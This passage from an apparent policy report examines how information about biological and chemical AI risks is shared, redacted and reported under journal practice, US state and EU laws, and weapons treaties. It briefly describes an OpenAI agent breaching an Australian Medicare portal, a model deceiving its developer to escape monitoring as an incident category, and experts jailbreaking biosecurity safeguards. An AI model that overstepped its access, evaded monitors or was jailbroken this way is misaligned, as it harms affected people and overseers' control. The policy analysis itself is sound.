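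Most participants saw this build-up of seemingly harmless parts as a significant risk. AI increases the risk because a model can find and combine scattered facts for someone who would never have located them. Judd's EBRC memo (2026), written for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium in the United States, describes the same problem in biological databases, whose designers never planned for models that can draw on many collections at once. It argues that these databases now need coordinated access controls.

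Checking every combination is impractical. The 1,196 models in Epoch AI's inventory form 714,610 pairs, not counting groups of three or combinations with data and laboratory services. It would be more practical for the authority to start from a short list of dangerous capabilities, such as the one Pannu and colleagues proposed, and check whether each new item supplies a missing part of any of them. Reviewers would need to see what the authority had already released, including to restricted groups, because two recipients could combine what they received.

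A combination can also become dangerous long after release, when the authority can no longer take the information back. Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University warned the workshop that future developments could make low-risk information high-risk. Several participants therefore preferred to start with limited access and widen it as reviewers learn more. The authority should be equally cautious with its own files, because they bring together the details that the procedure keeps apart.

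### Applying the questions to a model

For a typical model, the questions would probably lead to a division like this:

| Item | Public | Vetted recipients | Government only | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's existence | Name, developer, purpose, form of release | Missing safeguards on a tool already in use | Secret commercial or defence models | Nothing |
| Test scores | Overall result, distance from the threshold, uncertainty | Scores by type of task | Scores showing which steps towards a weapon the model helps with | Nothing |
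| Failed safeguards | The failure and its duration, after repair | Technical details, for those who can repair it | Failures that nobody outside government can address | Working instructions that no repair requires |
| Test questions | Subjects and method | Questions, for qualified testers | A reserve set, and questions drawn from secret work | Nothing |
| Dangerous outputs | Number and general type | Examples needed for a repair | Examples needed for national defence | Everything else |

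It is usually safe to publish that a model exists, even if outsiders cannot use it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, disclosed Model 2, an internal system that the company does not plan to release. The detail to restrict is which tools have safeguards. Epoch AI removed this information from its public inventory.

The public mainly needs to know how close a model's test scores came to a danger threshold. Scores for separate tasks are more useful to an attacker, but outside scientists need some of this detail to judge whether the tests were any good. That detail should therefore be shared with vetted recipients rather than kept inside government.

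When a safeguard fails, the timing of disclosure matters most. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic made the gap public that August. Announcing it while the classifiers were still off would have alerted every contractor to it, but the public had good reason to learn afterwards that it had lasted eleven months.

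Waiting for a repair doesn't work for an open-weight model. The authority could instead warn people who can block a later step, such as DNA manufacturers, and publish a general description once they have had time to respond.

Test questions are sensitive because of their content, and also because a developer that has seen them can train its model to do well, or to appear harmless, on those questions. Sharing questions among developers, as Pannu and colleagues suggest, saves work but weakens the test. Keeping a reserve set that no developer has seen would solve much of this problem.

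Dangerous outputs are the strongest candidates for deletion, because a tester who has confirmed that a chatbot gives harmful advice rarely needs to keep the advice. Urbina and colleagues withheld their toxic molecules from everyone. But defenders sometimes need the output itself, and in the best-known case in biology, researchers shared the dangerous outputs with companies that could use them for defense.

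### The DNA-screening study

Companies that make DNA to order are a checkpoint between a protein design on a computer and the physical protein. Under voluntary guidelines, they check who the customer is and use software to compare the ordered sequence with known dangerous ones. A team led by Microsoft studied whether this software would still recognise dangerous proteins after AI had redesigned them.

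Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used freely available design software to generate more than 75,000 variants of proteins of concern, all on a computer, and submitted them to four commercial screening systems (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*; reported in heise online's *Study*). The systems could not detect the variants reliably.

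The team told the screening providers privately before telling the public. The providers then updated their threat databases and adjusted their software. Security researchers treat software flaws in much the same way, informing the people who can repair a flaw and publishing once a repair is ready. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer that took part, told the National Academies workshop that the project had adapted tools from cybersecurity.

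In a second trial, the repaired systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. That figure does not apply to all 75,000 variants, because the team concentrated on those most likely to keep the original protein's function. Nobody knows how many of the missed designs would work, since their functions were computer predictions and, as Diggans explained, researchers can't make such proteins to see whether they are good weapons. The results therefore don't show that about 2,000 working toxins can pass the checks.

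The repair is also narrower than the percentage might suggest, because it helps software recognise altered versions of proteins already known to be dangerous. One scientist who commented on the study for the Science Media Centre, a British press office, saw a larger challenge in predicting which entirely new proteins might be harmful. The repair protects only against orders placed with companies that install it. Integrated DNA Technologies, another manufacturer in the study, concluded that the industry must keep testing its screening tools as design software improves.

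Other scientists needed the data and code to check the result, but publishing them could also help someone repeat the work for a hostile purpose. The team gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation based in Geneva. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how approved researchers can get access to replicate and extend the work. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms.

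Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. This guards against IBBIS running out of money, which would leave nobody to answer requests and make the restricted data useless. The rules provide for lifting restrictions when the danger has passed, and for another trusted body to take over if IBBIS closes.

There seems to be no public record of how many people have applied since, how long decisions take or whom the committee has refused, so the arrangement is hard to judge. The study is nearly as open to checking as an ordinary one if the committee approves qualified applicants within weeks, but readers have to trust the original team if it approves almost nobody. IBBIS could show which is happening by publishing yearly totals, which would reveal nothing dangerous.

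### The 2025 workshop and the journals

The US National Science Foundation sponsored the National Academies workshop, which drew 250 participants on 3 and 4 April 2025. They discussed how scientists should share computational biology research, but not whether they should do it. The proceedings record individual views, not joint recommendations.

Journals normally expect authors to publish their data and code. Valda Vinson of *Science*, who co-chaired the National Academies workshop, described three grounds for an exception. Editors often reject claims that the material is commercial property. They more readily accept privacy concerns, such as protecting patients or hiding the locations of endangered species. They handle biosecurity concerns case by case, usually by consulting several experts. According to the workshop proceedings, Vinson admitted that journals "don't really have a good general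 solution".

Expert reviewers may disagree about what to withhold. Diggans said that the reviewers of an early report on the DNA-screening project disagreed widely because their tolerance for risk differed. The most cautious had the greatest influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, the company behind the protein model ESM3, said that its reviewers agreed fairly easily when asked to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. An authority could likewise require anyone who wants to withhold an item to explain what an attacker would gain from it.

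The American Society for Microbiology has more experience than most publishers in reviewing worrying papers. It set up a committee to do this after a dispute that began in 2011, when two research groups made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board at first recommended withholding details of the mutations, but the journals and authors did not follow that advice. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who was on the board, told the workshop that the society's committee had asked authors for changes, but that its reviews had never led to a paper being rejected on safety or security grounds.

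Imperiale thinks publication is far too late to stop dangerous work, and many participants agreed. An author whom one journal turns down can try another. Preprint servers, which post papers before formal review, offer an earlier check. bioRxiv and medRxiv screen submissions and examine the worrying ones more closely. But some AI developers post their models on a website without publishing a paper. According to the National Academies proceedings, participants therefore wanted funders and universities to assess risks before the research begins.

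Six months after the workshop, *Science* published the DNA-screening study, with IBBIS controlling access to its data and code. To Microsoft's knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before. The decision covered one paper and set no general policy, but other authors can now cite it as a precedent when they ask an editor for similar terms.

### The arguments for openness and restriction

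Scientists have long argued for openness. During the cold war, a National Academies committee considered whether to restrict research that might help Soviet missile builders. It concluded in 1982 that the United States would gain more security from open scientific achievement than from secrecy. In 2004 another committee opposed restrictions on genome data from microbes, including possible bioterror agents. Russo reported in *NRC wants genome data unfettered* that the committee's chair, the microbiologist Stanley Falkow, said free exchange offered much more than restriction or registration would.

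Imperiale replies that potentially dangerous work now costs less than it did decades ago and is open to many more people, so the old balance of risks and benefits may no longer hold. Scientists already accept controls on data about human patients, and Imperiale suggests that they consider similar controls here.

Replication is perhaps the strongest practical argument for openness. Computational biologists share their code in 98% of published studies, according to Mac Gabhann, which lets others find mistakes and build on the work. Supporters of restriction answer that vetted scientists can do the checking, which is the theory behind IBBIS. This is a fair answer for a single study but a weaker one for a popular tool, whose errors are often found because thousands of people use it for purposes the developer never considered.

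Restrictions can also harm defence against disease. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University linked gaps in knowledge about the H5N1 bird flu virus to obstacles researchers in the field have faced. Sofroniew acknowledged that leaving viral data out of ESM3 made the model less useful to people developing vaccines. Jaime Yassif of NTI responds that most computational tools are not high-risk and would remain open under a tiered system. That depends on the restricted tiers staying narrow, and the influence of cautious reviewers in the DNA-screening project suggests that they may not.

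Restricting access could hurt scientists in poorer countries most. A committee can quickly recognise an applicant from a famous university, but may hesitate over one from a small, unfamiliar institute, even if that institute is closer to the next outbreak. NTI's framework makes fair access one of its two principles, and Vinson suggested asking less-resourced scientists to help write the rules. An authority could go further by paying for local institutions to verify applicants, so that applications from lesser-known institutes don't go unanswered.

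The main argument for restriction is that an authority can publish withheld material later but cannot recall dangerous material once it is released. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, agreed that release is irreversible but doubted that access tiers can work for every product. Once anyone has a copy of a model, the developer no longer controls who else gets it. Online access avoids this, but someone must pay for computers and staff for years, and university researchers advance their careers more by releasing open software than by carefully managing access.

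Advocates of openness also point out that determined people can get around restrictions by retraining a model on other data or working in a country without the rules. This is a good objection to restrictions aimed at governments, since a state with its own scientists can often produce what others withhold. It is weaker for restrictions aimed at small groups, which have fewer resources and may give up if a project becomes slower or more expensive. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for a few items that would save such a group a lot of work, and weak for most of what a model report contains.

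Public accountability is harder to reconcile with restricted access. Voters, journalists and independent scientists cannot judge whether a company is careful if the company decides what they see. The usual compromise is to let an outside reviewer read the full version, and recent reviews of Anthropic show both the value and the limits of this approach.

### What readers of a redacted report can miss

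Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a public version and a fuller internal one. In a section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. Readers of the public version have to judge that danger from a document with parts missing, and they face the same problem with reports on biological weapons.

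METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Examples that the company had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

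Someone who read only the public version could have accepted the correct rating but misunderstood the reason for it. If a model is safe because it cannot yet do much harm, a more capable successor may be dangerous, whereas good monitoring would offer some protection against both models. A government that relied on the public version would therefore have started from too favourable a view when deciding how closely to watch the company's next model.

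The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not know about any evidence the company had left out of it. Anthropic could also have redacted their review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers state that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

A summary can also mislead without hiding any examples. In the same August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Reporting only that a biological model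 remained below a danger threshold could conceal an equally narrow margin. The public part of a test result should therefore include the distance from the threshold and the uncertainty.

METR has developed a partial remedy. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR allowed Anthropic to redact non-public information but kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

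An authority could require every public summary of a biological or chemical model to come with such a statement from a reviewer who has read the full report. The reviewer could warn readers that the withheld parts make the safeguards look weaker, without describing the weakness. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer, although cryptographic methods and inspections can sometimes reduce the trust required. The reviewer would also need the right to publish the warning over the developer's objection, a right METR's reviewers did not have in October.

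## What developers report to governments

Four laws require, or soon will require, some AI developers to report on chemical and biological risks: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the US law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. Illinois largely copied both. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because the developers of the most advanced models operate in all of them.

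A hypothetical company can illustrate what the laws require. It has yearly revenue just above $500 million, sells a chatbot in Europe and the United States, and is training a new general-purpose model that is good at biology and chemistry and large enough to fall under all four laws.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of the largest general-purpose models, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | As in California, but not universities doing research | As in California |
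| Who receives reports | The AI Office in Brussels | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
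| In force | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

### Before release

The company's first duty is to notify the European Commission, possibly while the model is still in training. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, it must do so within two weeks of the model crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The company must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It can choose its own method or follow the AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025).

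Companies that sign the Code must consider whether a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. They start with a safety framework, which divides risk into tiers and describes the protections needed at each one. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires each company to estimate in its framework when a model will exceed the highest tier its models have reached so far. This estimate may be especially useful for biology, because it gives officials some warning before a more dangerous model exists. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release.

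Before putting the model on the market, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report on the risks it found, how it analysed them and what it did about them. EU confidentiality rules protect the report, and the company publishes a summary where necessary. Small and medium-sized firms may give less detail.

In California, the company must publish its framework online. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the framework to describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it uses outside assessors. The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

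The state laws cover chemical and biological weapons through their definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

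The 50-person threshold covers pandemics better than poisonings. If a model could help only with an assassination, the kind of small attack Blum expects from governments today, the danger would fall outside the definition, and the state laws would not require the company to assess it.

The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Most of the information a chatbot gives about older chemical agents probably comes from public literature, so a company could leave much of it out of its assessment. The exclusion is harder to apply to a model that guides a beginner through practical problems, because the published facts don't provide that help.

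A developer's own staff may use a powerful model for months before the public can. The state laws therefore require large developers to send the authorities summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California a developer may choose a different reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois it needs the state's agreement. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

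New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* prohibits a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names the company's main owners and the people officials can contact. Officials can use these contacts in an emergency, but registration does not give them any information about what a model can do.

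### At release

The state laws require developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report on or before the day they release a model. Smaller developers need only report basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. An ordinary system card can satisfy the requirement if it contains this information.

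None of the three laws specifies which biological or chemical tests a company must run, or how much detail a summary must give. A company that spent months testing its model with virologists could publish much the same paragraph as one that asked its model a few dozen questions. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which will make them easier to compare but not more detailed.

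The company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Neither California nor New York requires the company to send that version to the state. State officials receive confidential summaries about internal use, but for the release they get the same redacted report as the public. The AI Office gets the fuller Model Report. New York's office could narrow this difference in access, since it has the power to consider further reporting requirements.

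The state laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fines, and only large developers can be fined for breaking the reporting rules. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of the imaginary company's yearly revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

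The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law. The company may protect its secrets by banning notes and copies or by requiring the auditor to read the documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's right to see the report is subject to the same redactions, so the auditor may learn more than the government that required the audit. The audit concerns compliance, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass even if its biological tests are poor.

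Employees can reveal problems that the documents leave out. California and Illinois protect staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a serious danger to the public or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In California, if an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

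These protections could matter a lot for biology reports, because a tester may be one of the few people who know that a published summary omits a bad result. An engineer in another department might not be covered and would have to rely on general whistleblower laws. The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection. In Europe, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter considered existing protections too limited and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers.

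### After an incident

If something goes wrong, the time the company has to report it depends on where it is reporting:

| Rule | Time limit | Starts when |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The company discovers the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | The company determines that an incident occurred, or has good reason to believe so |
| Illinois | 72 hours | The company has good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
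| EU Code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The company learns that its model was involved |

All three states also require the company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For general-purpose models, the EU Act sets no number of days. It requires reports "without undue delay", according to the provision quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and the Code adds specific deadlines. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* describes limits of 2, 10 and 15 days for high-risk AI systems, a different category in the Act.

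Companies that follow the Code must also keep relevant records before any incident occurs. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that early signs of an incident are often scattered and may be overwritten by the time a company notices the harm. For biological misuse, the signs might be a series of queries that each looked harmless.

The deadlines apply only to events that count as incidents, and the state definitions are narrow. They cover harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. They also cover a model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's parameters counts only if it leads to death or injury. A hostile government could therefore steal a model with dangerous biological abilities, and the developer would not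 have to report the theft as an incident until someone was hurt.

The state laws also appear not to require developers to report attempted misuse that they stopped before it caused harm. Anthropic announced such a case in September 2026, when it said it had blocked scientists whose work could support biological weapons. An authority would most want to hear about this kind of event.

The EU's definition covers smaller harms. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), even one death counts as a serious incident if a model led to it directly or indirectly. A developer would therefore have to report a fatal poisoning carried out with its chatbot's help in Europe, but probably not in California unless the poisoning endangered more than 50 people. The EU definition still generally requires actual harm, so it too could miss a failed plot.

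A government may not learn of an AI incident until months after it happens. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The case did not involve weapons and is relevant here only because of the delay.

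At least 63 days passed between the breach and the government hearing about it, counting from the last day of June to the first day of September. That is about four times California's limit and 21 times the limit in New York and Illinois. The legal periods would have started only when OpenAI learned what its agent had done, so the company may have taken less than 63 days to report it.

A shorter deadline might have made no difference. The breach probably wouldn't have met the state definitions, because it apparently caused no deaths or injuries. It might have met them if the agent had deceived OpenAI's monitors in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The nearest category in the EU Code is a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days, but it isn't clear that a breach of an Australian system would qualify.

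A report under these rules would also have gone to California or Brussels, not to the Australian government. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect. American officials may pass reports to other authorities, but the state laws don't require the company to inform a foreign government whose system or citizens were affected. The same could happen in a biological case, where the developer, the user and the victims may be in three different countries.

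### Testing by government institutes

Judging a biological test requires specialists, and an emergency office or a financial regulator probably employs few. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there was assigned to follow the latest developments in AI. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute as a better example. It has no regulation to enforce, but it recruited technical experts from the leading AI companies by hiring quickly and paying salaries that were unusually high for government.

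The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models that companies give them voluntarily. In August 2024 the US center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release.

Testers may get much more access to a model than ordinary users. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described how UK AISI examined its safeguards against biological misuse. The testers received early versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policy documents, and access to the reasoning of the system that monitored conversations. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI published that number but kept the working attacks private.

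The institute's own publications on biology and chemistry tend to give general results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared the biological safeguards of two unnamed models released six months apart. Expert testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. They needed about ten minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. The report showed that safeguards had improved and that experts could still get past them, but it did not identify which company had the weaker model.

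The institute can publish much more about tests of hacking ability, as a more recent example shows. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) describes a test in which the two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network. The testers turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168.

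The institute named the models and disclosed its own mistake, so readers can judge how impressive the result is. An equally detailed account of a test on dangerous viruses could be an information hazard.

These agreements also leave the company considerable control, since it can refuse access to its next model. The state laws require a large developer to summarise how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't require it to publish a government tester's full findings. The office that receives developers' reports may therefore never see the best evidence held by another part of the same government, unless the two arrange to share it.

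### Developers and models outside the rules

The reporting laws are aimed at general-purpose models, but most biological and chemical AI models are specialised. Evo 2, the large DNA model described earlier, was trained with about a fifth of the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about one forty-fifth of the threshold in the state laws. Even a much larger successor might not have to be reported, because the state laws cover only models designed for general use. The EU rules require "significant generality" and exclude models used only for research before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*.

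Specialised models often come from universities and small firms. New York exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research on AI. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk in the future, and that it might then need to pass another law. Trajano, Jeselyn and Caballero-Anthony (2025), in *Strengthening Transparency at the AI-Biotech Nexus*, warn that private laboratories, start-ups and universities already do powerful research that governments don't see.

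Small firms may also be easier for a weapons programme to exploit. In the chemical weapons chapter of Reinhold and colleagues, Blum points out that a government could compel a domestic company to share its technology, fund it in return for know-how, or use hackers or insiders to steal from a foreign one. A young company often can't afford good defences. Large pharmaceutical firms are probably safer because they already work under strict regulation, so Blum recommends monitoring smaller companies individually. The AI reporting laws put the heaviest duties on the richest developers. This makes sense for chatbots, but it leaves out many of the chemical companies Blum wants monitored.

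The state laws count letting others copy or modify a model as a release, so a large developer must publish the same transparency report for an open-weight model as for one it sells access to. The EU exempts some free and open-source models from ordinary documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk.

Reporting becomes difficult after release, because the developer may learn of an incident only from the news or the police. A laboratory that fine-tunes a downloaded model on viral data would probably not count as a frontier developer under the state laws, because the definition depends on how much computing power the developer itself used, and fine-tuning takes little. The Code also requires signatories to protect a model's parameters from theft only until they publish them, since anyone can download them after that.

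The EU Act also excludes AI used for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence ministry could build a model that predicts the toxicity of new compounds without having to report it to the AI Office, even if the model was meant for developing protective equipment. The American laws exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activities, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

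Blum considers the European exclusion less damaging than it sounds. Civilian and military chemists use the same technology, so rules for civilian models also affect the technology that reaches military programmes. EU countries' own laws also ban the development of chemical and biological weapons. These bans apply to a ministry with a secret model as well as to a company, but they don't provide for routine reports on the model. Other governments would have to learn about such work through exchanges that states arrange among themselves.

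### Whether to wait before regulating further

Despite these gaps, Blum advised the EU in January 2025 to wait before adding new rules for chemical weapons. AI was changing quickly, and nobody had a clear picture of how people might misuse it in chemistry. Much of the evidence came from thought experiments and small studies. A law written too early could miss the real danger and slow down useful research, and it would be difficult to change later. If it hurt European companies badly enough, governments might remove most regulation.

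Blum also suspected that AI companies asking for early regulation might be hoping for weak or vague rules. The state laws give that suspicion some support, because they largely require companies to describe safety practices that the biggest developers had already adopted voluntarily, as the California legislature noted in SB 53.

While the EU waited, Blum wanted it to start drafting possible rules at once and decide what events would trigger them. Blum also wanted it to monitor the industry through patents, company takeovers, investment rounds and new products. The EU should fund fast studies of the risks, Blum thought, because a three-year research project would be out of date before it finished.

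The main answer to Blum is that a mistaken reporting duty does less harm than a mistaken ban. If a ban on some chemical models turns out to be a mistake, patients may have lost years of drug research. A reporting form with the wrong questions wastes some of companies' staff time, and the authority can rewrite it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation, without freezing the technology.

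Several of the laws make such changes fairly easy. California's Department of Technology must review the main definitions every year and recommend updates, though the legislature decides whether to adopt them. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation. The experts behind the EU Code's safety chapter recommended revising it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

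This is a good answer for modest reporting, but someone still has to make the revisions. The same European experts expected only about 5 to 15 companies to face the systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models could cross the EU's fixed computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission acted. Reporting can also be expensive for a small laboratory, and a poorly protected collection of reports would be a valuable target for spies.

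Waiting is easiest to justify for new restrictions on chemical models and hardest to justify for a short notice from developers about the most capable ones. Patents and investment rounds show where money is going, but they rarely reveal what a model can do or whether anyone has tested it for misuse. An authority could try a one-page notice for a limited period and let it expire unless officials can show that they used the information.

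## What states report to one another

Governments learn about one another's biological and chemical work, including the military work that AI laws exempt, mainly through three kinds of report: confidence-building measures (CBMs) under the BWC, declarations under the CWC, and national reports under United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540. None includes a question about AI models, although states may mention a model when answering other questions.

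### Yearly reports under the BWC

BWC members agreed on the CBMs in 1986 and began exchanging them in 1987. The CBMs are meant to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", according to the *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

Each government has a contact point, often a single official, who gathers information from other ministries. By 15 April the contact point sends forms covering the previous calendar year to the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), the Biological Weapons Convention's four-person secretariat in Geneva. The ISU posts them on a website but does not judge their accuracy. Every member can read all the reports, but according to the ISU's *CBM Report Submissions* page, the public can read only those whose governments have consented.

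| Form | Subject | Usual source of the information | Where an AI model might appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment | Health, agriculture and science ministries | In the description of a laboratory's work |
| A, part 2 | Biodefence programmes, with their aims, funding, facilities and staff | Defence ministry | Under research activities, if the government chooses to mention it |
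| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | Health and agriculture ministries | Nowhere |
| C | Policy on publishing research | Science ministry | In a list of published papers |
| E | Laws and regulations | Justice, trade and interior ministries | In a law that covers AI or the export of software |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 | Defence ministry | Almost nowhere |
| G | Vaccine factories | Health ministry | Nowhere |

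In 2011, members dropped Form D, which covered the promotion of scientific contacts. *BWC confidence building measures* describes this as the last substantive change to the system, so the current forms are older than every biological AI model discussed so far.

Suppose a defence institute trains a model to predict which variants of a virus would escape a vaccine. In part 2 of Form A, the government would give the institute's floor area, funding and number of staff, and might describe the project as vaccine research. The entry could be accurate and complete without revealing that the model exists. If the same work took place in an office with rented computing power, the government might not list the site, because the form mainly covers laboratories.

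### Declarations under the CWC

Unlike the CBMs, CWC declarations are compulsory. A country that joins has 30 days to tell the OPCW about any chemical weapons it holds and any plants that made them. After that, its national authority, the office responsible for the treaty, sends yearly declarations about industry. What it must declare depends on the chemical and the amount.

| Chemicals | What a member declares | What inspection follows |
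|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and close precursors with few peaceful uses | The few permitted facilities, what they made and what they plan to make | Regular inspections of these facilities |
| Schedule 2: chemicals with limited industrial uses | Sites that make, process or consume more than a set amount | Inspections of the larger sites, at 48 hours' notice |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Sites with a plant making more than 30 tonnes a year | Inspections of some sites making more than 200 tonnes, at 120 hours' notice |
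| Most other organic chemicals | Sites making more than 200 tonnes a year, with a lower limit for some types | Inspections of some sites, at 120 hours' notice |

Inspectors at an industrial site check that the activities match the declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. Members also declare their imports and exports of scheduled chemicals, so the OPCW can compare the seller's figures with the buyer's. Other governments can see much of this information under the treaty's confidentiality rules.

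These declarations do not cover AI models. A company that generates a million candidate molecules on a computer has made no chemical, so it has nothing to declare. If it then produces 300 tonnes of one of them, its government declares the plant but not the software used to find the molecule or plan its synthesis. A cloud laboratory that makes small samples of unlisted chemicals for hundreds of customers would normally produce far too little to require a declaration.

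### National reports under Resolution 1540

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. It binds every UN member, including countries outside the two weapons treaties. Each must bar these groups by law from acquiring such weapons, protect dangerous materials, and control its borders and exports.

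Each country had to send a first report on these measures to a committee of the Security Council. After that, a country adds information when it has something new or when the committee asks, rather than every year. It can also submit a voluntary plan for improving its controls. The committee keeps a standard table for each country listing that country's laws and controls.

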